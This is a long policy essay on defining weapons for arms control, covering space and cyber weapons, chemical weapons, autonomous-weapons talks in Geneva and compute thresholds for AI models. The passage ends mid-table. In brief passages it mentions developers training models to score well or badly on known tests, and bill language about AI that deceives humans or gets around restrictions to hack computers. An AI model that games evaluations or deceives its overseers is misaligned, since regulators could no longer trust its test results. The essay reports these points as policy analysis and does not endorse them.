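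These answers show which obstacles specialists recognise and make it unlikely that definitions were the only one, but they do not show which obstacle was decisive. Nobody has observed a cyber negotiation in which governments had a good definition but no political will, or the reverse, so the experts had no such cases to compare. The wording of the interview questions may also have influenced the answers. The interviewers began the part on cyber weapons by asking about the main challenges in general, but a later question assumed "the difficulty of defining a cyberweapon". Several of the obstacles also overlap. Dual use largely explains why a definition is hard to write and partly explains why verification is hard, so counting these obstacles separately makes the technical obstacles seem more numerous than the political ones.

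Pleil concluded that no control on the technology itself would work and that governments should prohibit certain actions instead. She said the experts saw no chance of verification because it would require so much intrusion. This agrees with Vaynman and Volpe's argument about disclosure, although the two teams used different methods.

### The wish for freedom of action

The rival explanation is that powerful states did not want limits, and complained about definitions because that sounded better than admitting it. *More security in cyber space* (Dittrich and Boening, 2017), a paper for Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, combines both explanations, citing the nature of computer networks and the lack of interest among "some key players" in changing the status quo.

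If definitions were mainly an excuse, a reluctant government should have found another objection when offered one. The United States did this more than once. The Reagan administration refused to discuss the performance limits that Moscow suggested in 1987. Rocca, replying to the PPWT in 2008, criticised the draft's wording but also rejected new limits on American space systems. A better definition would not have changed President Bush's national space policy of 2006, which had already committed the United States to opposing new legal regimes that restricted its access to space or its use of space.

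The explanation also fits Russia and China. Their definition would have prohibited the orbital missile defences they feared while leaving them free to build and deploy their own ground-based missiles. Each side objected, with some justification, that the other's definition was unfair.

This explanation fits the Carter administration less well, since its officials wanted at least some limits on anti-satellite weapons but judged in private that a ban would be extremely difficult to verify. Vaynman and Volpe object more generally that a wish for military advantage cannot easily explain why rivals fail to limit weapons when both would be safer without them.

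The timing of American policy suggests that neither dual use nor unwillingness in Washington fully explains the failure to reach a treaty. Satellites changed little between 1979 and 1981, or between 2008 and 2010, but the American attitude to arms control in space changed considerably with each new president, which dual use cannot explain. Unwillingness cannot explain why the more willing presidents also failed to obtain a treaty.

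On cyber weapons, the American scholars Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan gave different reasons in 2018. They argued that governments struggle to measure one another's strength in cyberspace, are unsure what effects their weapons would have in war, and could not easily monitor or enforce a limit. These problems could prevent an agreement even between governments that wanted one, because neither would know whether it was giving up more than the other. The problems have little to do with wording, since two governments could agree on exactly what a cyber weapon was and still not know how many the other had.

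These problems also make it harder to separate the effects of technology from those of political will. A government gains little from another government's promise if it cannot check it, so it has more reason to keep its own weapons. The technology therefore causes some of the unwillingness that diplomats encounter. But the United States and Russia also had other reasons to refuse limits, such as the value of missile defence or of spying on each other's networks, and better verification would not have removed them.

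### Why the Chemical Weapons Convention worked

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the strongest evidence that states can agree on a treaty despite dual use and a definition based on purpose. Chemical companies make tens of thousands of substances, and many plants could produce poison gas. The convention nevertheless has 193 parties, and the United States destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles in July 2023.

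Article II treats toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as weapons unless a party intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel. Munitions and equipment specifically designed for chemical warfare count as weapons too.

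The words about types and quantities are important because they let inspectors judge purpose from physical evidence. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and also of mustard gas. Inspectors can compare a factory's stock with the amount its ink production needs, and a government that stores hundreds of tonnes without an ink industry has no obvious explanation. The PPWT had no equivalent test of whether somebody had "produced or converted" a satellite as a weapon.

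The convention adds three lists, called schedules, to guide inspections. Schedule 1 covers substances with little peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and no party may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some legitimate uses, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals made industrially in large amounts, such as phosgene, and companies must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year.

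The lists do not limit the definition. Chlorine is on none of them, because it is essential for treating water and making plastics, but it became a prohibited weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on towns. The Novichok nerve agents were not listed either when Russian operatives used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. They were already illegal as weapons, and the parties added them to Schedule 1 the following year. The purpose criterion covered chlorine and the Novichoks, but inspectors also need the lists to decide which of thousands of plants to visit first.

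Governments still had to accept inspections, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to the mandatory visits that Western governments had insisted on. Negotiators then adopted "managed access" to protect secrets at military sites and chemical companies. Inspectors may demand to enter any site, but the host may lock away documents and cover sensitive equipment. According to Vaynman and Volpe, industry accepted inspections because chemical plants in many countries already reported to safety and environmental regulators, companies helped write the inspection procedures, and by the 1990s the technology was mature enough that competitors had few important secrets left to steal.

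Armed forces also had little to lose, because they had kept chemical weapons in specialised units and found only a narrow range of uses for them. Good drafting let governments carry out a decision they had become willing to make for other reasons, so the convention is weak evidence that drafting is the key to success. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, and in the convention's first 25 years no party requested one of the surprise inspections that managed access was designed to make possible.

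### What is missing in space and cyber

Some of the experts Reinhold and colleagues interviewed thought the general purpose criterion could be useful for cyber weapons. One described the chemical approach as punishing behaviour rather than the weapon itself, which is only partly right. The convention prohibits making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and inspectors watched parties destroy their stockpiles. It is therefore a precedent for controlling both dual-use objects and conduct.

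Space has some of the same conditions. Satellites are physical objects, they launch from known sites, and governments already license commercial operators. A space treaty could have its own Schedule 1 for equipment with no plausible peaceful role, such as guns and explosive warheads. It could also apply the test of types and quantities to repair craft. An operator with thirty repair craft and only three customers, for example, would not look commercial.

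But a small violation would matter more with space weapons than with chemical weapons. Armies need tonnes of poison gas to make much difference in a war, while a single interceptor could destroy a satellite that a country cannot quickly replace. Managed access would also be harder to arrange. At a chemical plant, the host can cover the control room and still let inspectors take a sample, but on a satellite, the sensors and thrusters that might reveal an interceptor are often the parts the owner most wants to hide. Armed forces also still want space weapons, as the American and Chinese disclosures of 2026 confirmed.

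Cyber weapons are further from the chemical model. Sarin has the same molecular structure everywhere, so a laboratory can check a sample against a list, but a programmer can rewrite a malicious program in an afternoon. Quantity does not indicate purpose, because one copy is as useful as a thousand. An expert in the interview study said that a military chemical programme needs a large infrastructure, whereas a cyber programme "could literally be one laptop". Another said that the general purpose criterion would not work unless investigators could find out who was behind an attack, which often takes months and relies on secret intelligence.

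Researchers have begun to look for substitutes for inspection. In *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, Reinhold (2023) proposes classifying cyber weapons by measurable technical features, and also proposes ExTRUST, a system that would let governments reduce their stocks of exploits together. ExTRUST uses cryptography to compare the flaws governments have stored without revealing their lists to each other. If two governments hold the same flaw, both learn of the match and can report the flaw to the manufacturer for repair. Showing an exploit to an inspector gives it away, and this method avoids that problem. But governments would have to enter their exploits honestly, and the system would not remove exploits that only one government had found, which are usually the most valuable.

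## 2014 to 2026, defining autonomous weapons in Geneva

Diplomats trying to limit autonomous weapons faced much the same difficulty as those trying to limit satellites and exploits, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that a pilot steers. They agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September 2026, but eleven weeks later they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

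The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Each of its protocols restricts one kind of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up on the CCW and wrote separate treaties, which the United States, Russia and China did not join.

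The parties held informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that by 2023 the group had agreed that states should limit the types of target these weapons attack and the duration and area of their operation. That year the parties told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let governments work on the content without first deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

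### Four definitions

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition to this directive. The directive's definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can switch off, but excludes "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

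When the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, it shortened "human operator" to "operator". Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change did not allow a machine to be the operator.

China proposed much narrower criteria in 2018. An autonomous weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It also had to kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. The law of war forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so most of what China described was already unlawful.

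British military doctrine of 2017 also defined autonomous systems narrowly, as those that could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide for themselves how to achieve the result their commanders wanted. A parliamentary committee complained in 2018 that this was out of step with other governments' definitions. Britain later stopped relying on the definition, but in 2024 the government declined another committee's request to adopt a replacement.

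The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a broad definition close to the American one. It covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The key criterion is that sensors trigger the strike, so the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will hit.

### What the definitions cover

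The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships from missiles since 1980. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, determines whether it is a threat, tracks it and fires, but the crew can stop the gun.

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and attacks if it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

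Many drones now carry software for the last part of an attack, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. In one version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed and the drone keeps following it after losing contact. In another, the drone looks for a vehicle itself after the link is lost. Both versions can use the same aircraft and camera.

| Weapon | United States | China, 2018 | Britain, 2017 | Red Cross |
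|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Harpy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Drone following a target its pilot marked | No | No | No | No |
| Drone choosing a target after losing contact | Yes | No, unless it also learns and kills indiscriminately | No | Yes |

The Chinese and British definitions cover none of these weapons as they normally work. A ban based on either definition would have required no army to give up anything. China could support a ban on using "fully autonomous" weapons in 2018 while continuing to develop weapons that its definition left out.

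The American and Red Cross definitions cover weapons that navies and armies have used for decades with little controversy. Read literally, they also cover landmines, which explode when a sensor detects a person or vehicle. The Pentagon avoids this result by exempting mines from its directive, along with cyber capabilities. The Red Cross accepts that mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons. It can use a broad definition because it does not propose to ban everything the definition covers. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others.

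### From a definition to a "characterisation"

In 2024 the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, began circulating a "rolling text", a draft he revised between sessions. It opened with a "working characterization" instead of a definition, so that governments could discuss rules without accepting the wording as the scope of a future law. The July 2024 version of the characterization, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), was almost identical to the American definition of 2012.

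Much of the later drafting concerned single words. In November 2024 the text referred to weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage a target", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The chairman dropped "identify" in May 2025 and put it back in December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that he also replaced "user" with "operator" and "death" with "loss of life".

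The word "identify" matters because people and machines both play a part in choosing a target. The Harpy's designers and users decide that enemy radars are lawful targets, fill the signal library and set how close a match must be. The weapon then matches a particular signal to the library. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages a target by itself, a government might avoid the rules by giving a person a nominal role in one of these steps. Sari therefore recommended returning to "select and engage" and treating identification as part of selection.

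On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report that kept all three verbs. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons with technological components "operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life". All 128 parties agreed to the text, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

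### How the agreed wording works

Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch said he understood the paragraph to characterise systems by what they could do and not by "the purpose for which a system was designed", according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose or primary function. This departed from the CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers, which bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use laser rangefinders. The PPWT's definition of a space weapon also depends on purpose.

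A definition based on capability usually covers too much when the technology is dual-use. That is less of a problem here because the system must include a weapon, which excludes an ordinary delivery drone. The group also planned two tiers of rules, prohibiting some weapons in the category and regulating the rest, so a navy could accept that the Phalanx was an autonomous weapon without expecting to lose it.

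The group disagreed most over how to exclude "fire-and-forget" missiles, which a person aims at a chosen target. One subparagraph excludes attacks on a specific target, or "specific group of targets", that people have determined. As an example, In den Bosch gave a particular military formation that people had identified. If people have only described a category, such as enemy radars, and the weapon identifies which objects fit that category, the definition still covers the weapon.

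Ireland's delegate saw a loophole and argued that the longer a weapon travels and searches, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 31 August. Brazil proposed taking into account the time and circumstances of the attack. The Red Cross, Panama and Bangladesh preferred the phrase "group of specific targets", which would have made it clearer that a person must choose each target. A commander who identifies a column of twenty vehicles may not have checked each one, and one of them could be an ambulance.

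Under the agreed wording, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, but the drone that follows a marked vehicle is not. The drone that finds a vehicle by itself is covered if it can kill people. Ukraine has already tested weapons of this kind. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The drones' maker said AI identified the targets and people selected only the area.

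A drone that can work either way is harder to classify. It fits the characterisation because of what it can do, but the subparagraph on specific targets may exclude it whenever the pilot marks the vehicle. A government could own thousands of these drones and claim that its pilots always marked the target.

States also disagreed about the word "lethal". South Korea and Israel wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force. Panama objected that the law of war protects people from injury as well as death, and civilian property too. Under the group's compromise, a weapon must be able to kill, but it stays in the category when a particular use only injures people or destroys objects. The Phalanx mostly fires at missiles, which have no crew, but it can also shoot down piloted aircraft, so the wording probably covers it.

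The group also replaced "functionally integrated" components with components "operating together". In den Bosch thought the meaning was unchanged. Sari disagrees in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the older wording excluded the station because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a changing network of sensors and computers might count as part of an autonomous weapon whenever it could help the weapon find a target. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment they have never regarded as weaponry.

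The characterisation does not cover software that only recommends targets to a person. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted this gap in an earlier draft and gave the example of AI tools that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. If an officer approves each recommendation in a few seconds, the system still falls outside the category, even though the software has largely chosen the targets.

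### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes that count as including states that were only open to negotiations.

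Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued the talks informally to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

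France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Both options offered a way to begin without settling the legal form. A Brazilian diplomat said that supporters of a treaty softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

On 21 November, negotiators announced that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028. Once they have a draft, the parties will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI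 killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What stood in the way of a treaty

By November the parties had agreed on a definition by consensus, and it was no longer the main obstacle. Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), and the ICRC (2026) had called the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" in August. At the conference, according to JURIST, Russia argued that existing law already governed autonomous weapons, and the United States said it preferred voluntary norms. Neither position depended on what counted as an autonomous weapon. Both governments had opposed new binding rules in March, according to ThePrint, and they still opposed them after the parties agreed on the wording.

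Governments agreed on the wording more easily because it created no obligations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the characterisation was only descriptive, and said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Ireland's delegate had called it futile to seek a watertight text before negotiations began. Governments will have more reason to dispute the phrase "specific group of targets" if it determines which of their weapons a treaty restricts.

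Verification would also be difficult, because an inspector would probably need to examine a drone's software to tell whether it can choose its own targets. Turkey insisted that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Vaynman and Volpe had placed drones in their "dead zone" because of this conflict between inspection and secrecy. The conflict helps explain why a military power might not want a treaty, but it does not explain the refusal to start negotiating one, because a government could have taken part and still rejected the result.

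### Commitments about decisions

Some governments have limited what people may delegate to AI, which does not require them to define a weapon. Rules of behaviour in space and cyberspace similarly restrict acts. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not have to define an autonomous weapon or disclose which AI systems their armed forces used. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

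The difference matters because AI could affect a nuclear decision before anyone makes it. A president who orders a launch because faulty software reported incoming missiles has still made the decision personally. The 2022 promise covers the warning system, but the Biden and Xi statement does so only if "control" is read broadly.

The Lima statement is not a treaty and provides no means of checking compliance. Biden left office two months later, and the statement does not legally bind any later president. Its force in 2026 therefore depends on each government's own policy. Under a US defence law of December 2024, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action.

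The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy applies to software that recommends targets as well as to weapons, so it covers tools that the Geneva characterisation leaves out. The United States introduced it in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, train the people who use it, test it for clearly defined purposes, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Its definitions of AI and autonomy are loose, but this matters little because it prohibits no category of equipment.

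The February version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that provision before seeking wider support. By late 2024, 58 governments had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not. The declaration remains voluntary, and no body judges whether governments keep their promises. In February 2026, about 35 governments signed separate principles at a summit on military AI in Spain, but the United States and China did not.

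## 2023 to 2026, defining the AI systems to be restricted

The Geneva description of autonomous weapons applies only to systems that include a weapon. General-purpose AI has no such identifying feature. A large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text, can draft a letter, repair software or look for a way to break into a computer, using the same stored numbers for each task. Lawmakers and researchers have tried to identify the models that need restricting by the amount of computation used to train them, by what they can do, and by the harm they cause or how people use them.

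### Thresholds for training compute

Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 introduced the best-known threshold. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, observe that the order's drafters worried about cyber attacks and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but based the legal trigger on an input, the use of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remained in use.

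The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. In the last days of Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department applied the 10²⁶ threshold to exports of model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Four months later, the next administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. California used the same threshold in a law on advanced AI in September 2025, and Senate bill S. 2938 uses it too. According to the legislation site CongressDocket, the bill would let the energy secretary propose another definition for Congress to approve.

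Two proposals are stricter. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), published a draft treaty with a much lower limit. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that part of the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations.

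| Text | Operations | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model; monitoring starts at 10²² |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10²⁵ | Work stops until a new department has set rules |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | The developer reports its safety tests to the government |
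| US export rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | 10²⁶ | Exporting the weights to most countries requires a licence, unless they are public |
| California law of 2025 | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish a safety plan, and all report serious incidents |
| Senate bill S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | The Department of Energy evaluates the model before release |

Under the laws now in force, developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, but the models are not banned. In Europe, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose the risks the law is concerned with. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them.

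Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹², or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would have the extra European duties, and the Sanders and Casar bill would stop the work, but the Californian law would not apply. Training on about 1.7 trillion more tokens would take the model past 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could avoid the Californian law by stopping before that point.

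The result also depends on the model's design, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, almost the same figures as in the example. But it uses only 32 billion parameters for each token, so training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below every threshold in the table except the draft treaty's.

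### What the number misses

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after a little more than two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using only 10²⁵. Cheaper hardware also pushes more ordinary models above any fixed threshold, so a threshold can come to include models it was not meant to cover while missing some that it was.

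Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes training operations a less reliable measure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models further on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had produced with its large R1 model. The small models became much better at mathematics and programming, but their totals do not include the operations used to train R1. New York's legislature tried to deal with this in a bill passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a very large one at a computing cost above five million dollars. To apply such a rule, a regulator has to find out where the training examples came from.

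Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each question. A model that writes out pages of reasoning before it answers can often solve problems that it gets wrong when it answers immediately. California counts the operations a developer uses to adapt a model after its first training run, but not those that customers use to run it.

Gupta and Reddie's best evidence against compute thresholds comes from small military models. Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 data centre chip. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun helps developers train a model to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such models fall far below all of the thresholds. This is a serious objection to using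 compute to measure military danger, but a weaker one to the European and Californian laws, which deal with general-purpose models and were never meant to cover targeting programs.

Training compute is an imperfect criterion, but it is much easier to check than intent. Nvidia's H100, a common data centre chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations would keep 25,000 of these chips busy for about 104 days. The developer would have purchase records, electricity bills and computer logs for that period, which an auditor could compare. Inspectors could not have used business records to check the laser limits that Moscow suggested in 1987, and there is no comparable record of whether a company meant its model to help attack power stations.

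### Tests for dangerous abilities

A law could instead restrict models that have particular dangerous abilities. To test for hacking ability, evaluators give a model an isolated network or a set of programs with known flaws, then record how many flaws it can exploit and how quickly. To test whether it could help someone make biological weapons, they may ask it expert questions or compare how well novices perform laboratory tasks with and without its help.

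These tests can measure different things. Gupta and Reddie discuss WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. A model may answer detailed questions about the ingredients of a nerve agent without being able to design a workable way to make it. Gupta and Reddie would rather ask the model to propose a synthesis and then assess whether it would work. They also think every test should specify the data, scoring, conditions and hardware, because changing any of these can change the result.

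A legal limit based on what a model can do is hard to set, because test results depend on how the model is tested. A model may fail to break into a network on one attempt but succeed within fifty, or succeed only after somebody connects it to better software. A law would have to specify how many attempts and which software to allow. Even then, a poor score shows only that the evaluators did not get the model to do something, and a customer with better instructions may manage it a month later. Developers can also train their models to do well or badly on a test they know in advance.

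Developers also cannot test a model's abilities until they have built it, so they could break a ban on building models with certain abilities and discover this only afterward. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving large training runs beforehand, but it would then have to predict a model's abilities from its planned size and training data, so the rule would again depend on compute.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

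The Sanders and Casar bill uses compute to define the systems covered by its temporary pause and capability to define those covered by its permanent ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covered systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level. According to Stan, the later text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that equalled people in most fields without surpassing them would fall under the earlier wording but perhaps not the later one.

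The bill reaches much further by also banning systems with "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even inside a company. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and recklessness would be enough for a conviction.

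Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions other traits, including a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Deception is a very broad category. It could include Pluribus, a 2019 poker program that bluffed professional players and whose main training run cost about $150. The words "could lead to" might exclude Pluribus, but a court would then have to predict which abilities will matter to future AI research.

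Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, citing the sponsors' own words. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both are traits listed in the bill. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

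The charge is largely right, although a court could read "automate" to mean automating the whole of AI research rather than parts of it. If the leading models have the listed traits, the ban would still apply to them after the pause ended. The sponsors' earlier statements do not remove the problem. According to Roll Call, Casar said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a law can exempt most AI and still prohibit every leading model. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and pointed to the existing bill to explain how such a ban would work. That bill uses the term once and does not define it.

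Some people who want strict regulation also objected to the plan. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* when the sponsors announced the plan. He supports a federal AI agency and could accept a pause lasting years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

### Defining the harm

Gupta and Reddie think the law should start from the harm governments fear. They define AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict. The definition also covers systems that "materially facilitate" such effects.

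A test of intent separates a terrorist who asks a model about toxins from a toxicologist who asks the same thing. But intent is hard to prove and often discovered too late, so Gupta and Reddie add capability as an alternative test. Under their definition, a system that can generate zero-day exploits is weaponized regardless of what its developer intended. Because meeting either condition is enough, the capability condition determines how broad the definition is, and the definition is less effects-based than they suggest.

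The definition covers small military models, as intended. It includes a program that recognises tanks for a Ukrainian drone and one trained on the Zhousidun dataset to find radars on destroyers. It excludes a crop-monitoring model because that model would need substantial retraining before it could find military targets.

Drug discovery software is harder to classify. Researchers have shown that they can easily make such a program generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them not on any official watchlist. Gupta and Reddie's definition includes harm that someone can cause with "low-resource modifications", so much pharmaceutical software could count as weaponized before anyone had modified it.

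The phrase "asymmetric advantage" extends the definition to intelligence analysis and logistics. Gupta and Reddie mean to leave out routine commercial efficiency, but an army could gain a real advantage from the routing software that a supermarket uses for its lorries. Their clause on psychological harm covers large-scale propaganda and disinformation designed to incite violence, disrupt important civic processes or imitate official communications. The clause is narrower than Russia's 1999 description of an information weapon, but a government could still describe foreign criticism before an election as disruption. The main Western objection to the Russian approach was that it allowed this kind of claim.

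Gupta and Reddie also argue that the lack of a definition made American policy unstable. When the Commerce Department withdrew the export rule in 2025, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss the threats that had prompted the rule. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers under a revenue-sharing arrangement. They think a definition of weaponization would have required officials to show that such changes were safe. This is possible, but a new president who wanted to sell more chips could also have changed the definition.

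Gupta and Reddie's practical proposal does not depend on that argument. A federal standards body would keep testing new combinations of data, algorithms and chips in a secure government facility. If tests showed that a few mid-range chips were enough to find software flaws automatically, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds. Officials would still enforce a number they could check, and they would have evidence for choosing it. Gupta and Reddie accept that developers could tune their systems to the tests and that whoever runs the facility would gain considerable influence.

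### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 the American company Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

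The arrangement began with an earlier version in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities to cause serious damage. Fable 5 therefore passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and some of the queries were harmless. In collaboration with the US government, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Such models had already helped defenders secure critical software. Defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw, so removing the hacking skill would have removed much of the defensive value.

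The table applies the definitions discussed above to Fable, Mythos and two more specialised programs.

| System | EU threshold of 10²⁵ | Precursor traits in the Act | Gupta and Reddie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-targeting model | Below | Probably none | Weaponized |
| Drug discovery program | Usually below | Perhaps one, if it can help design chemical weapons | Weaponized if conversion is easy |
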